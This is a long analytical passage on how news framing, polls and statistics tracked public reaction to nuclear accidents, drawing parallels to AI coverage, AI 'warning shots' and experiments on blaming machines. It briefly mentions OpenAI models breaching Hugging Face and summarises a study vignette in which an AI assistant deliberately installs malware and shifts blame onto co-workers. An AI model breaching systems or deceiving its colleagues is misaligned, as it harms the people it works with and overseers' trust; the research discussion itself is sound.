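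Gamson and Modigliani identified seven frames, which they called "packages" because each came with its own metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples and images. A cartoonist could evoke a whole argument by drawing a genie leaving a bottle.

| Frame | Gist | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | A society that wants growth must develop new technology, including reactors | For |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil producers | For |
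| Soft paths | Reactors belong to a wasteful, centralised way of life, and people should save energy and use the sun and wind | Against |
| Public accountability | Companies profit from reactors, hide the dangers and escape public control | Against |
| Not cost effective | Reactors are a poor investment compared with the alternatives | Against |
| Runaway | People have started something that they cannot control | Against, with some resignation |
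| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but there will be a terrible price to pay | Divided |

The critical frames suggest different remedies. Someone who accepts the public accountability frame can ask for reform, with tougher regulators and honest managers, much as Kemeny's commission did. The soft paths frame leads to abandoning nuclear power, and the runaway frame may do the same or may only leave people gloomy.

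The progress frame had almost no competition until around 1970, and it appealed to people of very different politics. As Del Pero notes in *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (2015), even the left-wing Students for a Democratic Society hoped in its 1962 manifesto for smaller, more humane cities that ran on nuclear energy. The earliest opponents of particular reactors complained mostly about spoiled scenery. The energy independence frame gained ground after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Critical frames became common in the news in the 1970s, and by 1979 the runaway and public accountability frames were the most prominent of them. The soft paths frame hardly appeared, although many activists preferred it.

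The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet applies this kind of analysis in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. He gives *Time* magazine's cover on the accident, which showed an ominous picture of the plant with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", as an example of the runaway frame. He also describes how supporters of nuclear power revived the energy independence frame after California's blackouts in 2001, and later promoted reactors as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions without giving up growth.

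### The accident at Fermi 1

On 5 October 1966 a blockage stopped liquid sodium from cooling part of the fuel at Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie south of Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. The owners repaired the reactor, ran it for a few more years and closed it in 1972, according to the Detroit weekly Metro Times. Journalists paid the accident little attention. In *McCain's Michigan Melt Down Madness* (Common Dreams, 2008), an opponent of nuclear power recalls that he was the Ann Arbor correspondent for *Time* and United Press International, forty miles away, but heard nothing about the accident until he came across John Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit* in the mid-1970s. Utilities kept buying reactors. Del Pero counts 68 orders between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 between 1955 and 1965.

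Gamson and Modigliani contrast this with Three Mile Island. Fuel melted in both accidents, and neither killed anyone at the time. In 1966 journalists saw nuclear power as a story about progress, so a mishap at an experimental plant did not mean much to them. By 1979 they had several critical frames that fitted the accident at Three Mile Island.

That is probably part of the explanation. But Detroit had no five-day crisis, no helicopter reading and no governor advising pregnant women to leave, and any of these would have made news even in 1966. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, also had the job of promoting nuclear power, so it had little reason to publicise a failure. I put more weight on what happened to the Fermi story afterwards. Before Three Mile Island, Fuller had already retold the facts of October 1966 as a near-disaster, Gil Scott-Heron had written a song named after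 the book, and the utility had replied with a book called *We Did Not Almost Lose Detroit*.

A cruder count over a longer period supports the same timing. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other issues for *Agendas and Instability*, to explain why policies that look settled for decades can change abruptly. They used the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazine articles. They also used congressional hearings to measure official attention, according to *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson. Coders judged each magazine article by whether its title would have pleased somebody in the industry. Titles on nuclear power were mainly favourable in the 1950s but mainly critical by the early 1970s. A title is weak evidence of an article's content, but titles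 would have had to become steadily more misleading to produce that trend by mistake.

Opponents' speeches and pamphlets changed early too. The thesis *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* traces four successive packages in anti-nuclear rhetoric, including the devil's bargain, over the 34 years up to the accident. A critical account of nuclear power was therefore already available to the reporters who arrived in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

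### *The China Syndrome*

Many of them had also just seen one at the cinema, or were about to. *The China Syndrome* opened on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter visiting a Californian reactor when an emergency begins. The operators trust a stuck gauge, conclude that the reactor holds too much water and come close to uncovering the fuel, a mistake very like the one at Three Mile Island. The plant's owners try to hide the dangers. An expert says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

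The film mostly follows the public accountability frame, setting a conscientious engineer against dishonest owners. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* describes it as accessible material for a press corps that knew little about reactors and as a frame of reference for a confused public. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, was among the reporters at Three Mile Island. In Power Magazine's *The Communications Failures Lessons of Three Mile Island*, he recalls that Harold Denton, the NRC's senior official at the site, took an evening off to see the film in Harrisburg, along with a few hundred reporters.

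Nobody can measure the film's effect on the coverage, because there is no similar accident without a film to compare it with. The film probably made the danger easier to picture, but it cannot have created the critical frames, which were already years old.

### Did the press cause the backlash?

Supporters of nuclear power have often blamed journalists for its decline in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) makes this argument at length. It quotes the British journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote in 1989 that the safety system at Three Mile Island had worked, yet nuclear power had been almost paralysed in America "as in no other nation". He was wrong on both points, since about half the core had melted and Austrians had voted in 1978 against opening their only finished nuclear plant.

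Better evidence comes from the Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group in Washington, which studied 13 years of nuclear coverage in seven major outlets and concluded that it had a "predominantly negative spin". The centre also found that between 69 and 82 percent of engineers, energy scientists and nuclear specialists favoured rapid nuclear development, compared with 24 percent of science journalists. It also compared coverage of Chernobyl with scientific opinion, and Reason's *Nuclear News Meltdown* (2011) calls the gap "huge".

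These findings make it plausible that news coverage was generally slanted against nuclear power. But the survey is a doubtful standard of accuracy, because whether to build reactors quickly depends on money and priorities as well as physics, and nuclear specialists have a stake in the answer.

The evidence from the accident goes against the charge of sensationalism. A task force of the Kemeny commission analysed the first week of coverage by the networks, wire services and major newspapers. According to Sandman, the commission had expected to find sensationalism, but 60 percent of the passages that were clearly either alarming or reassuring were reassuring. On technical questions alone, the figure was 73 percent.

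Much of the reporting was still poor. The task force called the coverage of radiation "abysmally inadequate" and compared some of the figures to a baseball score without the names of the teams. Its chairman, David Rubin, blamed confused officials as well as reporters who "knew shockingly little about nuclear power". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also faulted both officials and reporters, though it found no systematic cover-up. Sandman remembers NRC officials describing the danger from the hydrogen bubble in such heavy jargon that reporters thought they were denying it.

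He also gives a reason to distrust the 60 percent. During the crisis the company announced that the plant was "cooling according to design". A coder would have to mark that as reassuring. Local people could see that the authorities were worried and bewildered, and Sandman thinks such statements frightened them more. (He sells training in risk communication, as he points out himself.)

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a different explanation for how the press could alarm people. He proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of coverage, whatever its slant. On this view, a large number of reports in one week could have turned people against reactors even if most were reassuring. Gutteling, in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur tested the idea only indirectly, for instance by looking at the size of demonstrations in a given year.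 A frightening accident leads to both articles and demonstrations, and demonstrations lead to more articles. If Mazur was right, the charge of sensationalism is also much weaker, since journalists could have avoided the effect only by reporting less about a damaged reactor.

### Three disasters and three sizes of protest

Matejova (2023), in *Framing Environmental Disasters for Nonviolent Protest*, compared coverage of three disasters that led to protests of different sizes. In 2014 a waste pond at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia leaked, and a small protest followed. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 led to medium-sized protests in the United States, and the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 to mass protests in Germany. For each case she collected newspaper articles from the following year in the country where the protests took place. Two coders coded a random third of the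 1,549 articles. The table gives the percentage of articles that contained each frame.

| Frame | Mount Polley (small protest) | Deepwater Horizon (medium) | Fukushima (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 66 | 38 | 39 |
| Assigning blame | 43 | 56 | 18 |
| Economic effects | 26 | 35 | 30 |
| Human interest | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Against the industry | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The emotional and environmental damage frames were most common where the protest was smallest, although many scholars of protest expect emotional stories to bring people onto the streets, and environmental damage seems an obvious reason to protest. Of the five frames in the table, only opposition to the industry became more common as the protests grew. That fits Gamson and Modigliani's argument, because Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s. But the pattern comes from only three cases, each in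 a different country, and could easily be a coincidence.

The coders agreed well, with alphas for the frames between 0.84 and 1. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because Matejova tested agreement on only a tenth of the sample, about 54 articles. The morality frame, for example, got a perfect score but appeared in roughly 4 percent of articles, so its score rests on about two articles that contained it.

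### From counts to policy

Matejova states that her results do not show cause and effect. Her German case illustrates one reason. Within four days of the Fukushima accident, the German government had announced that it would shut the country's seven oldest reactors, at least temporarily. Almost all the articles in her sample period came after that decision, so they can hardly explain it, and some must have been reports about it.

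Officials also supply many of the frames that researchers count. Government sources appeared in 49 percent of the Mount Polley articles and 20 percent of the German ones, while activists appeared in 11 percent and 3 percent, respectively. When a regulator blames a company and a newspaper quotes it, the count reflects what officials already thought. If a new law follows, both the article and the law may result from that earlier opinion.

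Counting also gives every item the same weight. Morton Mintz's July 1962 report on Frances Kelsey would be a single entry in a content analysis of thalidomide coverage, though it probably did more for the drug law than hundreds of other articles. Counting can also miss decisions made out of public view, as when utility executives founded INPO, the industry's own inspectorate.

Baumgartner and Jones had stronger evidence than a single count can give, because they found that the tone of coverage changed before the accident and could compare that change with the timing of hearings and regulation. But electricity demand slowed in the same decade, and utilities had their own reasons to stop ordering reactors. In NS Energy, researchers who studied Fukushima coverage in two Belgian newspapers wrote that the link between reporting and policy change still needed much empirical work.

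### Frames that stood ready for AI

Studies of AI news have found a pattern similar to the one in the nuclear studies, but over a much shorter time. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that, before chatbots became popular, journalists wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or governance. Coverage later became more negative, especially in North America.

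Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. Human raters judged GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant in 96 percent of cases and Gemini's in 82 percent, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only loosely.

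North American articles more often used words such as "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", while articles elsewhere more often used "progress", "development" and "cooperation". The share of articles with a cautionary moral was 15 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions. This gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone, so they attribute much of it to a general habit of negative reporting. They also found North American outlets more negative in 4,000 comparison articles that were not mainly about AI.

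Controlling for tone probably removes too much. Articles that warn about AI are usually negative about it, so the adjustment takes out part of the caution that the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison articles are also an odd baseline. They came from the same search for AI stories, and the prompts in the study's appendix are about how a story presents AI, which is hard to judge in an article on something else.

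The keywords show that American journalists had critical frames for AI well before OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is less clear which ones. "Greed" and "exploitation" suggest the public accountability frame, in which companies are at fault, but "risk" could also belong to a runaway frame, in which nobody controls the machines. Piper and Pearman put accountability, safety, privacy and fairness into one category, caution, so their count does not distinguish demands for better-run companies from fear of the technology itself.

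*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* recommends that people who want to influence AI policy shape the media environment before a warning shot happens, perhaps with realistic fiction. A warning shot is a harmful but limited AI incident that people expect to prompt action against worse ones. The nuclear history is better evidence for preparing early than for relying on fiction. By the time *The China Syndrome* opened, opponents of nuclear power had spent about a decade on lawsuits, hearings, ballot measures and protests, and the film's makers could not have known that the Three Mile Island accident would happen twelve days later.

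## Surveys and experiments on how the public judges an accident

Newspaper counts don't measure what readers believed, but pollsters asked the public directly after Three Mile Island. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reviews more than forty polls on nuclear power published between April 1979 and January 1980.

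In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, or what Deborah Stone would call an accidental causal story. Majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger. Forty-four percent rated the NRC's performance well and 41 percent rated it badly. One person in four thought the press had greatly exaggerated the danger.

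Few people wanted to abandon nuclear power, however. At most 15 to 20 percent supported closing every reactor for good and building no more. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70 percent thought engineers could perfect safety systems enough to prevent another accident of the same kind. Kemeny's commission reached much the same judgement that autumn, blaming the people in charge and recommending reform.

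### Support for new reactors

Pollsters have long asked Americans whether the country should build more reactors. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) lists 35 years of answers, and the table shows a selection, in percent.

| Date | Favour | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61 | 22 | Before Three Mile Island |
| 5 April 1979 | 52 | 42 | Eight days after Three Mile Island |
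| 15 April 1979 | 44 | 43 | Eighteen days after |
| 22 May 1979 | 52 | 42 | Eight weeks after |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 | No new accident |
| April 1983 | 27 | 65 | No new accident |
| January 1985 | 26 | 67 | No new accident |
| 19 May 1986 | 19 | 78 | Three weeks after Chernobyl |
| June 2005 | 34 | 64 | No new accident |
| July 2008 | 44 | 53 | No new accident |
| April 2011 | 33 | 64 | Five weeks after Fukushima |

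Support for nuclear power was slipping before the accident at Three Mile Island. In the Harris polls, supporters led opponents by 39 points in 1976 and by 26 shortly before the accident. The lead shrank to 1 point in mid-April 1979, recovered to 19 by August, and fell again when Kemeny's commission reported in late October. By January 1980 it was 12. Supporters had lost about as much of their lead in the three years before the accident as in the ten months after it.

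The low point in April is also less dramatic than it looks, because support fell by eight points between 5 and 15 April but opposition rose by only one. Most of the difference came from people saying they had no opinion, and five weeks later they had opinions again.

Opposition to a reactor near home shows the earlier shift most clearly. Gallup connects the sharp rise in this opposition between 1976 and 1986 with both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But Harris found that people opposed a local plant by 56 to 35 percent in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, and CBS News and the *New York Times* found virtually no change when they repeated the question just after the accident. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who had compiled three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap, also stressed in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that a majority opposed local plants before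 the accident.

The largest fall in support in the table, 20 points between November 1980 and April 1983, came when there was no accident to explain it. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because ABC stopped polling with Harris after 1980. Rosa linked the decline to the build-up of nuclear weapons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. If he was right, many people were judging reactors partly by their association with bombs.

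Opponents already outnumbered supporters by more than two to one before Chernobyl, which then raised opposition by about ten points. Other polls suggest that Chernobyl was the turning point. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, based on the archives of the Roper Center for Public Opinion, dates the first majority against new plants to Chernobyl, at 62 percent. Rosa also wrote that the public was ambivalent until Chernobyl, but he used polls by Cambridge Reports, whose interviewers listed new reactors among several proposals for dealing with the energy crisis. Whether Americans turned against new reactors before Chernobyl or because of it therefore depends on which company's question one trusts.

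Fukushima raises a similar problem. ABC described the 64 percent opposition in April 2011 as a spike, but although that was a sharp rise from 2008, the figure was the same in 2005. Researchers who have surveyed Americans every year since 2006 provide a better baseline, because annual data make it much easier to distinguish a drop from ordinary fluctuation. They report in Innovation News Network that more than half of those with an opinion supported nuclear energy before Fukushima, and that support then fell significantly.

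Support has since recovered. *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61 percent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Gallup's only majority against it since 1994 came in 2016, five years after Fukushima, and Gallup suggests that cheap petrol had made energy seem less urgent. In March 2026, 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since Gallup began asking in 2013, according to *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Gallup's full results (2026) show that 53 percent would still oppose a plant in their own area, down ten points from 2001. The history of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima has not changed in that time, so the accidents' effect on opinion evidently depends on what else people want from reactors.

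### What two polls can hide

Comparing polls taken before and after an accident can give a wrong measure of its effect on public opinion in several ways, as the nuclear polls show.

The wording of a poll question can affect the result more than an accident does. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points with the amount of reassurance in the question. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were resolved, while only 21 to 26 percent objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. The two results are compatible, since both groups wanted safety first, but campaigners on either side could have quoted one of them as public opinion. The questions were not randomly assigned, so some of the 40-point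 gap may come from differences between the polls, but it is much larger than the 17-point fall in support between 1976 and mid-April 1979.

Poll results also depend on the polling company. Bisconti Research (2026), whose surveys have received funding from the nuclear industry, found 77 percent in favour of nuclear energy and 23 percent opposed, with nobody undecided. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support more nuclear power in the country* (2023) found that 56 percent favoured more nuclear power that year. Someone who compared a Pew poll taken before an accident with a Bisconti poll taken after it might mistake the difference between the polls for a rise in support caused by the accident.

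Polls taken after an accident also reflect other events. In 1979 Americans named fuel shortages as the country's most important problem after inflation and the cost of living. Concern about fuel probably raised support for reactors while the accident at Three Mile Island lowered it, so the polls may understate the accident's own effect. In West Germany, support for nuclear power was higher within a year of the accident than before it, which Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, attributes to the crisis in Iran.

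Pollsters sometimes try to avoid these problems by asking people how an event changed their minds. After Three Mile Island, 42 percent told Cambridge Reports that they were less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42 percent said it had made no difference. After Fukushima, 38 percent told Quinnipiac that they were less likely to support new reactors. These answers are easy to misread, because a person who has opposed reactors for years can choose "less likely" to restate that opposition.

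A panel study, which interviews the same people each time, solves part of the problem by showing how many of them changed their minds. Suppose that support for reactors in a sample of 1,000 falls from 50 to 45 percent. Fifty people may have turned against reactors, or 125 may have turned against them while 75 moved the other way. Polls of different people cannot distinguish the two cases, although four times as many people changed their minds in the second.

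People's views before a nuclear accident affect how long their reaction lasts. *Chernobyl's Other Legacy* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) draws on an analysis of Three Mile Island to describe this pattern. Undecided people become opponents and stay opposed. Supporters waver, and some return to their old view if they do not feel personally affected. Existing opponents become firmer. If this is right, support recovers only through returning supporters, so the recovery should be weakest in countries where many people had been undecided. Some of the sharpest rises in opposition after Chernobyl were in Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30 percent of people had been undecided.

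Only a panel study could show that the people who changed their views were the ones the theory identifies. Hohenemser and Renn cite one by the psychologist Bas Verplanken, who questioned the same people before and after Chernobyl. Such studies are rare because a researcher must happen to have interviewed people shortly before an unexpected accident. They also have weaknesses, since some participants drop out and the rest may follow the news more closely because they expect more questions about it.

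### Chernobyl's fallout and European opinion

Chernobyl exposed many countries to different amounts of radiation, so polls from several countries could show whether opposition to nuclear power rose more where the dose was higher. Hohenemser and Renn compared the average dose in about ten Western countries with the change in opposition. Opposition rose by about 30 points in Finland and Greece, by 12 in France and by 6 in the United States, which received almost no fallout. The correlation between dose and the rise in opposition was 0.82 immediately after the accident, where 1 is a perfect match. A year later, more than half of the added opposition had disappeared, but the correlation was still 0.79. Hohenemser and Renn called the public's response "surprisingly rational".

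The sociologists Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). They report that, among four countries, only West Germany saw a large surge of anti-nuclear protest after Chernobyl. The increase was modest in Switzerland and small in France, and the Netherlands had none. West German campaigners were already fighting a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, leaving campaigners with little to protest against.

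Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared opinion in 1978 and 1987. The balance moved against nuclear power by 70 points in Italy and 52 in Denmark, but by only 8 in West Germany, and it moved in favour in France and Belgium. They argue that people adjusted their views to what their governments had done, and came to see reactors as unavoidable where the state kept building them despite protest.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two pairs of researchers measured different things. Hohenemser and Renn measured opinion over about a year, while Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests and followed opinion over nine years that also included Three Mile Island, so their nine-year figures are weak evidence about Chernobyl in particular. Their claim that Western countries were about equally affected is hard to accept as a claim about radiation, since the estimated average dose in Austria was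 almost nine times that in France. It is more reasonable as a claim about what people could know in the first weeks, when one rain shower could contaminate a clean district. The evidence fits the view that public opinion changed roughly in line with exposure, while people's willingness to march depended on whether a movement was ready to organise protests.

Exposure does not fully explain these opinions, however. Nobody can see or feel fallout, so people had to learn about it from journalists and officials. Governments in countries with higher doses also tended to take stronger precautions, such as keeping cows off the grass and restricting the sale of vegetables. Hohenemser and Renn acknowledge that these warnings may have increased opposition. Britain is a partial exception to the pattern, because its average dose was small but the share of people who wanted no more nuclear stations, or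 wanted existing ones closed, rose from 53 to 75 percent between March and May 1986.

Renn describes a survey of 1,965 West Germans that gives further reason to doubt that opposition was a response to personal danger. Only 15 percent were convinced that the fallout would damage their own health, and 46 percent denied that it would. Yet more than 70 percent wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy, including many who felt no threat to themselves. Renn suspects that people directed their frustration with months of contradictory official advice at domestic reactors.

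The connection with fallout also seems to weaken with time. Kalmbach points out that Britain and France received similar amounts and that both governments at first assured people there was no health risk, but the two countries' later debates about Chernobyl differed greatly. Ten years after the accident, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg coordinated a survey in five countries. He reports in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* that Spaniards rated the risk from eastern European reactors as high as Swedes did, although Sweden is much closer to the reactors and Spain had received almost no fallout.

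### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Experiments avoid the problem of other events influencing people's judgments, because a researcher can give random groups the same story with one detail changed. Edmond Awad and other researchers used this method to study blame for car crashes. In an early version of their work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

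When the second driver overrode a first driver who had done nothing wrong, participants blamed the second driver, and did so about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both were at fault, because the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the person. In the version published in 2020, Awad's team warned that the public might under-react to faulty automation and that juries might therefore do too little to make such cars safer.

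The Lion Air crash resembles the cases in which both drivers were at fault, since the software went wrong first and the pilots failed to correct it. The experiment suggests that many people would have found the pilot-error explanation natural even if Boeing had had no interest in promoting it. It cannot show that this happened, because Boeing and the FAA, not a sample of the public, responded to the crash by reminding pilots of existing procedures.

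Other experiments have produced different results, and *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, by Hong, 248 people read about accidents caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. They blamed the self-driving car more, especially when the victim died. In another, by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about a person, an AI system or a corporation making a decision that put others at risk. When the decision led to harm, they blamed the AI system less than the person or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer think people look for a human who can properly bear the guilt, such as the machine's creator.

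Some of the conflict may come from who else was available to blame. Hong's participants judged one driver at a time, so those judging a machine could not also blame a human driver, while Awad's participants could also blame a person in the same car. This difference does not explain the results of *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reports that participants blamed the machine more whatever the type of accident and whichever driver was in charge. The same paper states that people blame a "man-in-the-loop" more than a machine in that position, which is difficult to reconcile with that finding. Together, these studies suggest that people have no fixed tendency to blame machines or to excuse them.

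### One failure and the rest of the category

Spillover is easier to study in an experiment than in a poll. In 2023 Chiara Longoni and colleagues published 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, mostly about government welfare programmes. Participants who read that an algorithm had made a wrong decision thought less of other algorithms with similar duties. They generalised less when a human official made the mistake. The researchers argued that people see algorithms as more similar to each other than humans are.

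Manoli and colleagues extended this from mistakes to wrongdoing. One group of participants read about an office assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and got co-workers into trouble. A comparison group read about an assistant who downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. In both groups, some people learned that the assistant was a person and others that it was an AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave immorally.

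The first experiment had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. The second had 684 participants, who rated all AIs and all humans, and this time the assistant had a name, Ezal. The table gives the average ratings of the group the assistant belonged to.

| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
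| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. Manoli and colleagues estimated that this effect explained about 13 percent of the variation in ratings, which is substantial for a short story about an imaginary office. The difference between chatbots and people was too small to be statistically reliable. In the second experiment, Ezal's wrongdoing raised the rating of AIs in general by 1.1 points and left the rating of humans in general almost unchanged. That contrast explained about 4 percent of the variation.

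Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans, but the table supports only the narrower claim that participants' opinion of AIs changed more. Even after reading about a malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. The larger change need not be prejudice. Everybody has met hundreds of people, so one dishonest human assistant adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity, whereas a person who has used two chatbots learns more from a third. Software also comes in identical copies, so users have better reason to generalise from one copy to the next than from one colleague to another.

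The nuclear polls are consistent with this. After Chernobyl, about 70 percent of Americans thought a similar accident could happen in the United States, although American utilities did not use the Soviet reactor's design. In West Germany, a quarter of respondents thought the average German reactor was as risky as a Soviet one. Most people had never seen the inside of a reactor. Air travellers know their technology better, at least as passengers, and few of them stopped flying because of the 737 MAX. Familiarity is probably only part of the reason, because flying also takes passengers where they want to go, while a reactor's neighbours get no such direct benefit.

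### From a short story to a real accident

As in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, participants usually read only one account, with no rival. Manoli and colleagues describe a malicious assistant and its co-workers, but not the firm that built it or a regulator who might have tested it. Stuart and Kneer's result suggests that adding the firm would have drawn some blame away from the machine. The assistant also acts on purpose, unlike the 737 MAX's software.

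Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited, more than they had expected, mainly because these people could not correctly identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human. Those who remained were probably more attentive than the average newspaper reader. The researchers also did not ask the same people again weeks later, which would have been worth doing, since American opinion of reactors changed so much between April and August 1979.

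Most important for policy, people can have a lower opinion of AIs without supporting a rule or a ban. The nuclear polls show how much these attitudes can differ. In 1979, most Americans distrusted the company and expected further accidents, but the public opposed closing the plants by 60 to 23 percent. After Chernobyl, USA Today's pollsters asked opponents of new reactors about the existing ones, and 47 percent would have kept them running, while 45 percent would have shut them down.

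Testing how a frame affects policy would require a different experiment. Researchers could give random groups the same facts about the Lion Air crash but explain it to each group differently, as pilot error, a design defect, corporate concealment or a failure of regulation. Another group would read all four explanations, as newspaper readers eventually did, and a last group would read none. Each group would then choose between more training, a redesign, a prosecution and a new law. If the groups that read one explanation chose different remedies, but the group that read all four split the same way as the group that read none, framing would matter mainly in the first days, before the rival explanations appeared.

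The results on AI may already be out of date in one respect. Only 27 percent of participants in Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, and 21 percent in the second, used AI or robotic devices at work. The researchers suspect that people with so little experience cannot easily tell one AI from another. As more people use several competing systems every day, they may come to blame one model's failure on the company that made it rather than on AI in general.

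## Statistics on what happened to the technologies afterwards

Utilities, not poll respondents, decide whether to order reactors. To measure how the accident at Three Mile Island affected American reactor building, researchers have to estimate how much would have been built without it, which nobody can observe. Economists face the same problem when they study medicines after thalidomide or air travel after a crash, and their results depend heavily on the comparison they choose.

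### American reactors before and after 1979

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Three Mile Island therefore did not ruin a healthy industry, as is popularly believed. The figure does not show that utilities would have cancelled the other 60 percent anyway, but yearly counts from the US Energy Information Administration help assess that.

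| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), an earlier essay by the same two researchers, adds that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. It first cites demand for electricity, which grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s and by about 3 percent from the late 1970s. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more, so they had little use for new plants of any kind. Interest rates near 20 percent around 1980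 did the most harm to plants that took a decade to build.

The accident therefore did not cause the collapse in orders. It may have prevented a later recovery, but the surplus lasted at least five years after 1979. By then a 1978 law had also made it easier for utilities to buy power from independent companies instead of building plants.

Utilities cancelled 46 reactors in the five years before 1979 and 60 in the six years starting in 1979, so the rate rose only from about nine a year to ten. But the later cancellations came after much more work had been done on the reactors. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, count only three reactors that utilities abandoned during construction before the Three Mile Island accident, against 32 between 1980 and 1984. They take this as a sign of how much damage the accident did. Part of the contrast, though, arises because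 many reactors ordered in the boom of 1972 to 1974 were still on paper in 1977 and under construction by 1981.

*Abandoned Nuclear Power Projects* (Patel, 2018) reports that owners gave varied reasons for abandoning reactors. The clearest case of a direct effect from an accident is Forked River in New Jersey. Its owner, which belonged to the same group as the owner of Three Mile Island, abandoned the project in 1980, citing financial difficulties that stemmed from the accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, scrapped two reactors at Phipps Bend in 1982 because aluminium plants in the South were closing and demand had slackened. In Virginia, a utility had already cancelled two reactors at Surry in 1977 for lack of demand. These explanations need some caution, since a company that wanted its customers to pay for an abandoned plant had good reason to blame events outside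 its control.

### Construction costs

American reactors were getting more expensive and slower to build before the accident. The quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build, but the shortest construction time rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. Koomey and Hultman think the new safety rules may have affected these reactors most, because they were far enough along in 1979 and 1980 that builders had to redo work. Weak demand also gave utilities a reason to build slowly in those years, and the two effects are hard to separate.

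The owners of the Zimmer reactor in Ohio abandoned it in 1984, when it was 97 percent complete. It had cost $1.6 billion against an original estimate of $240 million, and they expected to spend another $1.5 billion to satisfy the NRC, which had halted parts of the work over safety violations. Stricter enforcement after 1979 probably contributed to the decision, but the project also had defective welds that inspectors had never checked.

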